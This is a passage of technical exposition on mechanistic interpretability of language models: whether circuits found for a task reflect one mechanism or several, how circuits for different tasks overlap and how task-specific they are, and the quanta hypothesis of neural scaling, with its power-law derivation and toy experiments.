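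The researchers then asked whether one task can be a mixture too. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the order or number of names, the phrasing of a sum, or the list position of the item the model had to recall. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. A circuit "transfers" to another variant if it does about as well there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise from the limited number of test prompts.

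| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In most pairs, transfer worked in only one direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first of eight items scored 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93 on them. But the eighth item's circuit worked well on prompts about the first. Rai and colleagues point out that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

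They take the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their best evidence for distinct mechanisms. Replacing people's names in IOI with labels such as "Person X" led to this two-way failure in all three models they studied. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

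Some of the other failures were narrow. One circuit fell short by 5.9 points, against a noise level of 5.3. The noise estimate covers only the choice of test prompts, and a different sample of the 600 discovery prompts would have produced somewhat different circuits. The count of seven is therefore uncertain, but the failure with names and labels is hard to dismiss because it recurs in every model.

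If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, one remedy is to sort the prompts first. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and their version works like this:

1. Score every edge on every prompt separately, using EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
3. Compress each record, which has about 10,000 entries for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama, to 20 numbers. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most.
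4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, which assigns each prompt to the group with the nearest average.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

In all three models, when prompts from different tasks were mixed, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the mixture of IOI and sequence completion split into seven groups, four with only IOI prompts and three with only sequence completion prompts.

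The results were weaker within single tasks. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the method placed all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits from these groups divided clearly by variant in four of the seven cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

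Rai and colleagues say the groups are only hypotheses, because errors in the EAP-IG attribution scores carry over into the grouping, and because the result depends on the clustering algorithm, the distance measure and above all K, the number of groups. On mixtures of different tasks, a statistical rule chose K. Within single tasks that rule split the data too finely, typically into ten groups where there were two or three variants, so the researchers set K to the number of variants they had written. They didn't tell the method which prompt belonged to which variant, but they did give it the number of variants, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

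They still argue that circuit research should aim for one circuit per mechanism instead of one per task. A circuit that merges several algorithms is harder to interpret, particularly in the parts the algorithms share, and averaging may recover only fragments of a mechanism that the model uses on few prompts. But researchers must then work out what each group of prompts has in common, which may have no short description in human terms. With a task label, they at least know what the circuit is supposed to explain.

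### The same question about a picture and about text

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger change of input. They gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in an image form and a text form. In one task, the model counts the bananas in a picture or in a written list. For each form, the researchers kept the smallest circuit of attention heads and single MLP neurons that recovered over 80% of the model's performance. On average, the image and text circuits for the same task shared 18% of their parts.

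The researchers split each circuit by position in the prompt and measured overlap on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected between random circuits. Overlap was close to zero where the model processes the picture or list, 12% where it processes the question, and 38% at the last token, where it produces the answer. The 12% is surprisingly low because the question is the same text in both versions.

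They then swapped parts between the image circuit and the text circuit. Swapping the parts that process the question or the parts that produce the answer reduced performance only slightly. Swapping the parts that process the picture or the list reduced performance to the level obtained with random parts. So for most of the computation, the two circuits have different parts that can do the same job, and they differ in function mainly in how they process the data.

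Image activations come to resemble those for the matching text only in later layers, which Nikankin and colleagues suspected was too late to help much. Copying the image activations from later layers back into earlier ones raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text.

### When two circuits count as two mechanisms

None of the available measurements directly tests whether the same parts and operations handle two inputs, so this is hard to establish.

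Overlap between circuits is the easiest evidence to measure and probably the least reliable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) penalised a circuit search for reusing edges and found circuits with little overlap that were each faithful to the same task. Two circuits can therefore differ because of redundancy in the model or because of the search method, even when the task and prompts are the same. Rai and colleagues found that the Llama circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for the same kind of sum in words shared only 35% of their combined edges. Yet each circuit, when tested on the other's prompts, scored within 0.03 of the circuit found for those prompts, or better. Two entity-binding circuits in Qwen shared more of their edges, 46%, but neither transferred to the other's prompts.

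Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs recur across a task's prompts far more than circuits of single neurons do. So whether two prompts appear to use the same mechanism also depends on which of these parts the circuits are built from.

Transfer between circuits is a better test because it measures what the parts can do. If transfer fails in both directions, that is fairly good evidence that the mechanisms differ. Success is weaker evidence that they are the same, because a circuit that merges two mechanisms will transfer to both kinds of prompt. The circuits in these tests are also large. For Llama, 5% of the edges is about 50,000, so a circuit can include many edges that a given prompt doesn't need.

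Comparing signals shows what passes between a model's parts, but signals vary with every input, and some of that variation is just different data passing through the same procedure. For example, Pythia-160M's circuits for "working at the store" and "commuting to the station" fell into different clusters. The main difference Franco and colleagues found was that the second wording contains "to" twice. Head 4.5, which processes the repeated name in both prompts, also acts on the repeated "to". That looks like one operation applied to an extra word, and few people would call it a second mechanism.

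The ABBA and BABA prompts in GPT-2 small are a harder case, but several findings support two mechanisms. The circuits separate cleanly without any information about name order, and Rai and colleagues, using quite different scores, also found that most ABBA prompts fell in one group and most BABA prompts in another. The signals that reach head 9.9 at "to" have negative similarity between the two circuits, and those at the attended names are almost unrelated. The "second item" rule gives the right answer for BABA prompts but the wrong one for ABBA prompts, so the model can't be using it for both. The ABBA circuit also scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, against 0.85 for the BABA circuit, as expected if the ABBA circuit lacks something that BABA prompts use.

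One can still argue that this is one mechanism with varying inputs, since head 9.9 attends to a name and copies it in both cases, and many of the signals feeding the circuit match. For example, head 3.2 on BABA prompts receives nearly the same signals as head 4.7 on ABBA prompts, but the Jaccard distance counts their edges as different, so it overstates how far the procedures differ. The BABA circuit also transfers to ABBA prompts, where it scored 0.55, close to the ABBA circuit's own 0.59. When Rai and colleagues repeated the search by ablating each edge directly, the BABA circuit scored higher on ABBA prompts than the ABBA circuit, 0.93 against 0.87.

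The transfer scores don't show whether the two name orders use the same mechanism, because a circuit made of edges doesn't specify the signals those edges carry. The BABA circuit could work on ABBA prompts while carrying different signals than it does on BABA prompts. It also has about 1,600 edges, ten times as many as a typical ACC++ circuit for the same task, so it could easily contain the routes for both name orders.

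The most plausible account of the evidence is that GPT-2 small has one way of copying the name and at least partly different ways of selecting it. Whether this counts as one mechanism or two depends on what we want to explain. A single mechanism can explain how the model outputs a name that appeared earlier. But to predict which name it will choose in an unusual sentence, such as one that lists the names in a different pattern, we need to know about the "second item" signal and when it operates.

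Researchers could test this account by removing the "second item" signal from the input to head 9.9 on both kinds of prompt and leaving everything else unchanged. If selection works differently for the two name orders, the model should get worse at BABA prompts and stay about as good at ABBA prompts. If it got worse at both by a similar amount, the clusters would reflect different inputs to the same procedure.

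## When one mechanism serves many tasks

An attention head that copies a name could also copy a colour, so the circuits for different tasks may overlap. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium by comparing IOI with Colored Objects, a task whose prompts list three objects with their colours and then ask for the colour of one. They traced both circuits by path patching, looking only at attention heads.

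The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and Colored Objects take similar steps and share 25 (78%) of the 32 heads found in either one. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is the object in the question. "Content gatherer" heads, which replace IOI's inhibition heads, pass information about this object to the end of the prompt, and the mover heads copy its colour. The model therefore uses the repeated word to look up the answer, whereas in IOI it has to avoid copying the repeated name.

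GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the Colored Objects prompts correctly. It always chose one of the three listed colours, so guessing would have scored about 33%. The inhibition heads were active, but they acted on all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Altering four heads to make the circuit act more like the IOI circuit raised accuracy to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than overlap alone, because the researchers used their knowledge of one circuit to repair another.

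Any two circuits might overlap somewhat, but Merullo and colleagues point out that a large overlap isn't inevitable. The circuit that Michael Hanna and others found in GPT-2 small for completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit. Still, Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need the same steps as IOI. To interpret an overlap of 78%, we also need to know how much the circuits of unrelated tasks overlap.

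### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani measured this for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (CopyColors), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They measured accuracy on 200 prompts per task that they hadn't used to find the circuits.

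Li and Subramani defined a task's consensus circuit, S, as the parts that are in the top 10% for at least half the prompts. They then measured three properties of S.

**Consistency** is how far the same parts recur from prompt to prompt:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, summed over prompts i = 1, …, n

Here Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, |·| is the number of parts, and P is the share of prompts whose circuits must include a part for it to be in S. If a prompt's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them are in S, that prompt contributes 0.875.

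**Necessity** puts a number on the comparison between S and its random control set:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 100%, and accuracy is 90% without the control set and 30% without S, necessity is 0.6.

**Specificity** is how much more a circuit matters to its own task than other circuits do. Write D(A, B) for the points of accuracy that task A loses when the researchers ablate task B's circuit. Then:

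specificity gap of A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

If ablating addition's own circuit lowers performance on addition by 70 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 69, the gap is 1 point, and calling the first circuit "the addition circuit" would be misleading.

Li and Subramani computed all three for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks and for circuits made of single MLP neurons. They used both EAP-IG and RelP.

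| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse@50% | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's prompts but are barely specific to that task. Neuron circuits are much more task-specific, but the neurons that recur across prompts are only a tiny fraction of the neurons used on each prompt. The pattern held when activations were replaced with their averages instead of zero.

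MLP blocks account for much of the result for the larger parts. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and a prompt's circuit is limited to about 24 parts. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so the circuits for addition and for a science question were almost certain to look alike. The IOI and logic circuits in the Gemma models were identical. The measure of necessity is also weaker for these circuits, because only about two MLP blocks remain outside them. No control set can have the same make-up as the circuit, and the control probably does less damage for that reason alone.

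Li and Subramani tested whether the few parts that differ between tasks' circuits account for what is specific to each task. They split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive parts and ablated them separately. Ablating the shared parts usually did the most damage. Ablating the exclusive parts typically harmed other tasks as much as their own, which suggests that many of these parts are noise from the attribution method. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive parts removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

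The researchers also tried sparse autoencoder features as parts, but only in Gemma 2 2B. Under EAP-IG, feature circuits had a mean reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, about the same as the 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, so features gave a more compact description but had the same weakness. A dictionary four times as large didn't improve reuse on the three tasks they tested.

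Averaging over prompts can mislead, as it does for IOI. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Fine-grained circuits for other tasks may likewise be task-specific partly because they include neurons that respond to a task's characteristic wording but don't perform the computation we want to understand.

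Consistency also changes during training. In the released checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, reuse of heads and MLP blocks was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. However, accuracy on most of the tasks was near chance for much of the run, so it is hard to connect the decline to task performance.

### When two attribution methods disagree

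EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Knowing which method produced a circuit would therefore help you guess its contents more than knowing its task.

EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which inflates the 0.56 overlap. But RelP selects more heads, and its circuits for different tasks still overlapped by about 0.38, more than the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped with each other. The methods already differ in how they score the parts. On the same prompt, the rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.36, where 1 would mean that they ranked the parts in the same order. RelP circuits also tend to sit in later layers.

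Some of this may come from the setup, because Li and Subramani take RelP's gradients only at the corrupted prompt and EAP-IG's from blends of both prompts, so the methods estimate slightly different effects. EAP-IG scores higher on necessity (0.56 against 0.11), but that mostly reflects the damage done by removing many MLP blocks and doesn't make its circuits better descriptions of a task. The contrast between coarse and fine parts is the safer finding because it appears under both methods. A claim that a task depends on a particular set of heads is much less safe if only one method supports it.

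### Formal and functional language

Neuroscience offers a division of tasks based on more than the names people give them. Many researchers hold that the human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond to words and grammar, whether heard or read and in any language, but not to mathematics, music or computer code. Kyle Mahowald and others built on this to distinguish formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They suggested that language models might do better at functional tasks if they separated the two as the brain does. Critics dispute parts of this account, including its reliance on brain imaging.

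*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) uses ten tasks and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to test whether the division appears without anyone building it in.

| Kind | Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | Continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Refer to a heroine as "she" |
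| Formal | Negative polarity items | Prefer "never" where grammar rules out "ever" |
| Formal | Hypernymy | Name the category that roses belong to |
| Formal | Wug test | Form the plural of an invented noun |
| Functional | IOI | Name the person who receives the object |
| Functional | Entity tracking | Recall what a particular box contains |
| Functional | Colored Objects | Recall the colour of an object |
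| Functional | Greater-than | Choose an end year later than the start year |
| Functional | Country-capital | Name a country's capital |

They also ran the last task in reverse, from capital to country. For each task and model, they used EAP-IG on 500 prompts to find the smallest circuit of edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The average circuit size ranged from 0.71% of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for Colored Objects.

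Differences in size make circuits awkward to compare, so the researchers used recall alongside the Jaccard overlap, which they call intersection over union (IoU):

recall(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₂|

Suppose C₁ has 400 edges, C₂ has 100, and they share 80. Their IoU is 80/420, or 0.19, although C₁ contains most of C₂. The recall of C₂ by C₁ is 80/100, or 0.8, which reflects this containment.

If models had something like the language network, formal circuits would overlap strongly with one another and little with functional ones. Hanna and colleagues found little overlap almost everywhere. The median IoU was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. The highest was 0.43, between the two directions of the capital task. IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking averaged 0.27, which extends Merullo and colleagues' finding to larger models.

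The researchers then clustered the tasks, treating two tasks as close if their circuits overlapped to similar degrees with the circuits of all the others. The clusters didn't match the division between formal and functional tasks. The greater-than task was grouped with three formal tasks, and hypernymy was grouped with IOI, Colored Objects and entity tracking.

Hanna and colleagues measured recall and found that circuits for functional tasks don't generally contain the circuits for formal ones, even though functional tasks posed in words presumably require some grammar. Recall depended mostly on the size of the circuits. They also tested two tasks without ordinary language, arithmetic in symbols (in Llama-3 8B only) and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with formal circuits, so the small overlap doesn't come only from language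 in the functional prompts.

Every task's circuit included all the MLP blocks, which the researchers call an "MLP backbone." They say this backbone accounts for most of the overlap between circuits. But excluding it lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10, so other shared edges must account for much of the remaining overlap.

The results were different when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. On the usual faithfulness scale, the median score was 0.11 for a formal circuit on another formal task and 0.14 for a functional circuit on another functional task. When circuits of one type were run on tasks of the other type, the medians for the two directions were 0.01 and 0.05. Clustering tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks in one group that contained no functional tasks. This grouping was stronger with circuits made of nodes or neurons.

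Hanna and colleagues give this test more weight than overlap, since including an important part raises the score more than including a trivial one. They compare it to experiments in which people do two tasks at once, where any drop in performance suggests that the tasks draw on the same resources. I would put the result more cautiously than "the division appears in models", because even tasks of the same kind have low scores. A circuit for one formal task usually can't do most of another. The models don't have one set of parts for language in general, the feature of the brain that motivated the study. At most, formal tasks depend on somewhat similar parts, and five tasks of each kind is a small sample to generalise from.

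### Groups of tasks that recur across models

Broader groups of tasks do appear when researchers look at activity instead of circuits. In a study of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, Hu and Ramachandran (2026, *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*) recorded attention-head activity on 22 tasks in nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they measured how far each head's activation differed from its average over all the tasks, and clustered the tasks by the cosine similarity of these profiles.

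Five groups recurred across the nine models:

- formal or structured problems, such as checking brackets and solving logic puzzles
- completing short passages
- reading comprehension
- factual retrieval
- multiple-choice selection

"Formal" has a different meaning here than in the study by Hanna and colleagues, where puzzles about symbols would count as functional tasks. Surprisingly, identifying the language of a text grouped with the formal problems in seven models, perhaps because models treat it as pattern matching. A commonsense question-answering task did not group consistently with any other task.

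On a standard measure, cluster separation was highest with two groups, the formal problems and everything else, and this split was identical in all nine models. Separation was lower but roughly level around five groups, and Hu and Ramachandran chose five as the finest division that was stable across models. The two-way split is therefore the stronger finding.

These groups differ from circuits in two ways. First, subtracting the average over tasks removes whatever a head does for every task, so general-purpose activity can't blur the groups as it blurs circuits. Second, the profiles record activity without testing whether it affects the answer. The same study shows why such a test matters. After quantization, tasks whose profiles changed more tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.377 over 198 pairs of task and model. Holding the model and the category of task constant reduced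 the correlation to 0.05, which showed that the type of task had produced most of the apparent connection.

Each model has different heads, but the same tasks group together across models because they produce similar patterns of activity. Human labels as broad as "reading comprehension" may therefore match something real in how models process text, even if labels for narrower tasks don't pick out separate parts of the model.

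### General-purpose parts or too coarse a division

Two explanations could account for the low specificity of circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. Models may really reuse general-purpose parts, or each head or block may be so large that different computations happen inside it.

MLP blocks probably appear in the circuits for many tasks mostly because they are large. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If addition used one set of them and science questions a completely different set, both circuits would still contain the block, and ablating it would damage both tasks. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 except between the two ARC tasks, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. We would expect this if tasks used different neurons in the same blocks. But the small overlap doesn't rule out that a block also does some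 basic work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a usable form. The neurons for this work could drop out of attribution scores because they behave the same on clean and corrupted prompts.

Comparing edges instead of parts also reveals more differences, since two tasks can use the same block but connect it differently. That may partly explain why the median IoU in the formal-functional study was only 0.11, but the overlap between most tasks there was low even for circuits of nodes. The metrics may matter too. Li and Subramani scored parts by their effect on the probability of the right answer, so any part that raises that answer above all other words gets credit. For most tasks, the formal-functional study compared right answers with specific wrong ones.

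The evidence for genuine reuse is better for attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six of their tasks, three of them heads. One head sent 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, a common pattern in heads that have nothing useful to attend to. Another sent 74% to the body of the prompt and favoured whatever mattered to the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. Finding the relevant words is a plausible general-purpose function, but the researchers analysed only 16 prompts per task.

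Other studies find heads that serve a family of related tasks. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes heads that pick out the items in a list that meet some condition. Heads found for one of four selection tasks, such as choosing the first matching item, also worked for the other three, but they failed when the model had to count the matches. Heads found for counting partly worked for selection, so counting seems to use the selection mechanism plus something else. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to reuse material from earlier in the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but they kept recovering a strong common component that worked across kinds of relation.

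The same attention head can perform different computations in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, kept the facts in a prompt fixed and changed only the task. Each prompt stated whether links existed from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One instruction asked about the link from A to B, and another asked about the link from B to C. The researchers then kept the written instruction the same and took the average difference in activations between the two instructions, which they added as a vector to an early layer. The models answered as though they had received the other instruction. The same later heads responded to a different fact, and their outputs affected subsequent heads differently.

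To measure this, Mohapatra and Bassett built two linear maps, one before the edit and one after it, that predict how a later head's output changes when an earlier head's output does. Using the map that matched the condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B. How much a head's role depends on the task therefore seems to vary between models. Where the effect is large, a circuit diagram that lists the head under both tasks omits an important difference in its role.

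There is also evidence that some heads are specific after all. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablated random subsets of heads many times and recorded the accuracy each time. They modelled the result as a sum of separate effects:

accuracy ≈ baseline + Σ (effect of each ablated head)

They then fitted the effects with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of important heads. Across models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ablating as few as five heads cut performance on a target skill, such as mathematics or writing code, by up to 60% while leaving unrelated tasks largely intact. They also found "universal heads" whose removal damaged many tasks at once. The five specific heads aren't a complete circuit, since the models performed poorly when they kept these heads but lost most others.

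These findings conflict less with Li and Subramani's than they seem to. A circuit with 10% of a model's heads and MLP blocks includes both task-specific parts and parts that every task needs. Removing the shared parts can damage the model so badly that differences between tasks can no longer be measured. With only the top 1% of parts, Li and Subramani's addition circuits were task-specific in most models. The gap of 0.7 points is therefore good evidence that an ordinary 10% circuit doesn't isolate a task, but much weaker evidence that no head or block is specialised. Li and Subramani also tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and Bair and colleagues report that larger models tend to have more localised skills.

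Smaller parts don't solve the problem by themselves, because circuits made of neurons or features aren't consistent. Groups of features might do better than either larger or smaller parts. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped sparse autoencoder features by how strongly they responded to a large collection of tasks. They tried between 10 and 300 groups, and a combined score for clustering quality and interpretability was highest at 270. Suppressing the groups most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did, and the groups partly matched across three models.

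This is encouraging evidence of specificity at an intermediate size, but the peak is close to the largest number of groups tested, and people defined the tasks that shaped the groups. Computing Reuse@P for such groups would help show whether the same ones recur across prompts within a task.

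## The quanta hypothesis: skills as discrete pieces learned in order

The methods covered so far all depend on tasks that people chose, including the feature groups that Sun and colleagues built from a collection of tasks. The quanta hypothesis starts instead from how a network's loss falls. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that predicting text breaks down into a very large number of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out one algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't. The name alludes to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks, not to the quantization of a model's weights.

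The quanta hypothesis is meant to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly with more parameters or training data, even though particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. The loss roughly follows a power law, so each doubling of parameters or data reduces it by about the same proportion. If a model learns each quantum in a jump, and learns thousands of them at different times, the average over all the jumps can still look smooth.

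If this is right, quanta would be model-native units in a strong sense. In a short 2023 talk with the same title as the paper, Michaud presented the search for quanta as a way to identify the right things to explain.

### The three claims

Michaud and colleagues divide the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Many prediction problems decompose into a list of quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Which quanta it has learned determines how well it performs.
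2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. An optimally trained network learns the most useful ones first, and a larger network or more data simply gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which the quanta are useful for prediction follow a power law, so a few are useful constantly and a great many only rarely.

The second claim implies that a large model learns everything a small model learns, and more, and that it uses the same methods for the skills they share.

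### From the claims to a power law

Call each token to be predicted, together with the text before it, a sample. The simplest version of the model assumes that every sample depends on exactly one quantum. Number the quanta from the most to the least frequently used. The probability that a random sample depends on quantum k is

p(k) = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

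Suppose that a sample has an average loss of b if the model lacks its quantum and a lower loss of a if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the expected loss

L(n) = a · [p(1) + … + p(n)] + b · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a) · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The model therefore pays the unavoidable loss a on every sample and an extra b − a on the samples whose quantum it lacks. To estimate the share of such samples, replace the sum with an integral. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n upwards is n^−α/α, so

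L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The loss above the floor a is thus proportional to n^−α, a power law with exponent α.

If α = 1, 60.8% of samples need the most common quantum (1/ζ(2), where ζ(2) is about 1.645), 15.2% need the second and 6.8% need the third. After a model has learned 10 quanta, about 5.8% of samples still need one it hasn't learned. After 100, about 0.6% do. If a missing quantum adds 3 bits of loss to a sample and a learned one adds none, the average loss falls from about 0.17 bits to 0.018. Learning ten times as many quanta therefore cuts the average loss to roughly a tenth, even though each quantum is either learned completely or not at all.

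Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions about the losses. For example, if the loss from an unlearned quantum is higher the rarer the quantum is, the formula gains a logarithmic term but is still close to a power law.

The scaling law for parameters assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters can then hold about N/C quanta, so the excess loss is proportional to N^−α.

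"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a model learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ samples that use it. A training set of D samples contains about D · p(k) samples for quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D · p(n) = τ. With α = 1, τ = 100 and a million samples, n ≈ 78. With a hundred million samples, n ≈ 780, so learning ten times as many quanta requires a hundred times as much data. In general, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The predicted exponent for data, α/(α+1), is smaller than the one for parameters. The predicted exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

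### A toy problem with 500 subtasks

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues created a dataset, called multitask sparse parity, with the required structure built in. Each input has 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask uses its own fixed set of three of these random bits, and the answer is whether their sum is even or odd. If subtask 7 uses bits 4, 31 and 90, and those bits are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the answer is "even". The subtasks appear with power-law frequencies, with α = 0.4.

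The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The average loss fell roughly as a power law with the number of parameters, the number of training steps and the amount of data. When they measured the loss on each subtask separately, it stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of how frequent the subtasks were, and averaging the loss over all subtasks gave a smooth curve.

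The exponents matched the theory only approximately:

| Resource | Predicted exponent | What Michaud and colleagues observed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | Too low for small α, too high for large α |
| Training steps | α/(α+1) | Consistently too high, for example 0.45 instead of 0.29 at α = 0.4 |
| Data | α/(α+1) | Much too high for small α |

The time to learn a subtask was proportional to its frequency raised to the power −0.81, not −1 as the theory assumes, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. The mismatch for data probably comes from stopping training at the lowest test loss, before the network had learned every subtask it could. When training continued past that point, the number of subtasks learned grew with the data about as predicted.

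The experiment shows that discrete learning can produce a smooth overall loss curve, but its subtasks are unusually favourable to the hypothesis. Knowing two of the three relevant bits reveals nothing about whether the sum of all three is even, so a network that has learned only part of the solution does no better than chance. Partial knowledge probably does help with most of the skills involved in predicting text. For example, someone who knows a little French can guess the next word of a French sentence better than someone who knows none.

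### Losses on single tokens in real language models

Michaud and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. They measured the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on each of about 10 million tokens. Across the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve.

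If that exponent is α, the list of quanta must be extremely long. Halving the excess loss would require more than 4,000 times as many quanta, and a model that had learned a million of them would still lack the quantum it needed on about 30% of samples.

In the simplest version of the theory, every sample has a loss of either a or b, so a histogram of losses should have two peaks, but the histogram of Pythia losses does not. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens, but these tokens contributed little to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000. This counts against the assumption that all samples have the same two possible losses, but not necessarily against discrete skills, since some tokens are harder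 to predict than others even for a perfect model.

The researchers also plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. On some tokens, the loss dropped once, at a particular size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. They use terms from genetics to describe the difference. A token is monogenic if its loss depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, and polygenic if many quanta each improve the prediction a little. On this reading, most tokens in natural language are polygenic. The categories are the ends of a spectrum, and they only make sense if the first two claims are true.

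Polygenicity lets the hypothesis account for smooth loss curves, but it also makes the hypothesis much harder to test. Suppose a token's loss falls from 8 bits to 2. Two quanta worth 3 bits each would produce two visible steps. Twelve quanta worth half a bit each, learned at different model sizes, would produce a curve indistinguishable from gradual learning when measured at only seven sizes. Enough small steps can fit any smooth curve, so smooth curves can neither support nor refute the hypothesis.

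A sharp drop might also be a chance difference between two runs, because Michaud and colleagues had only one training run per model size. Averaging over several runs with different random starting points would show whether the drop remains. Oskar van der Wal and others have since released 50 additional Pythia runs, which should make this easier.

Polygenicity is also a problem for using quanta as units. Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta by grouping tokens with similar gradients, which required assuming that each token depends on only one quantum. They say this assumption is probably unrealistic.

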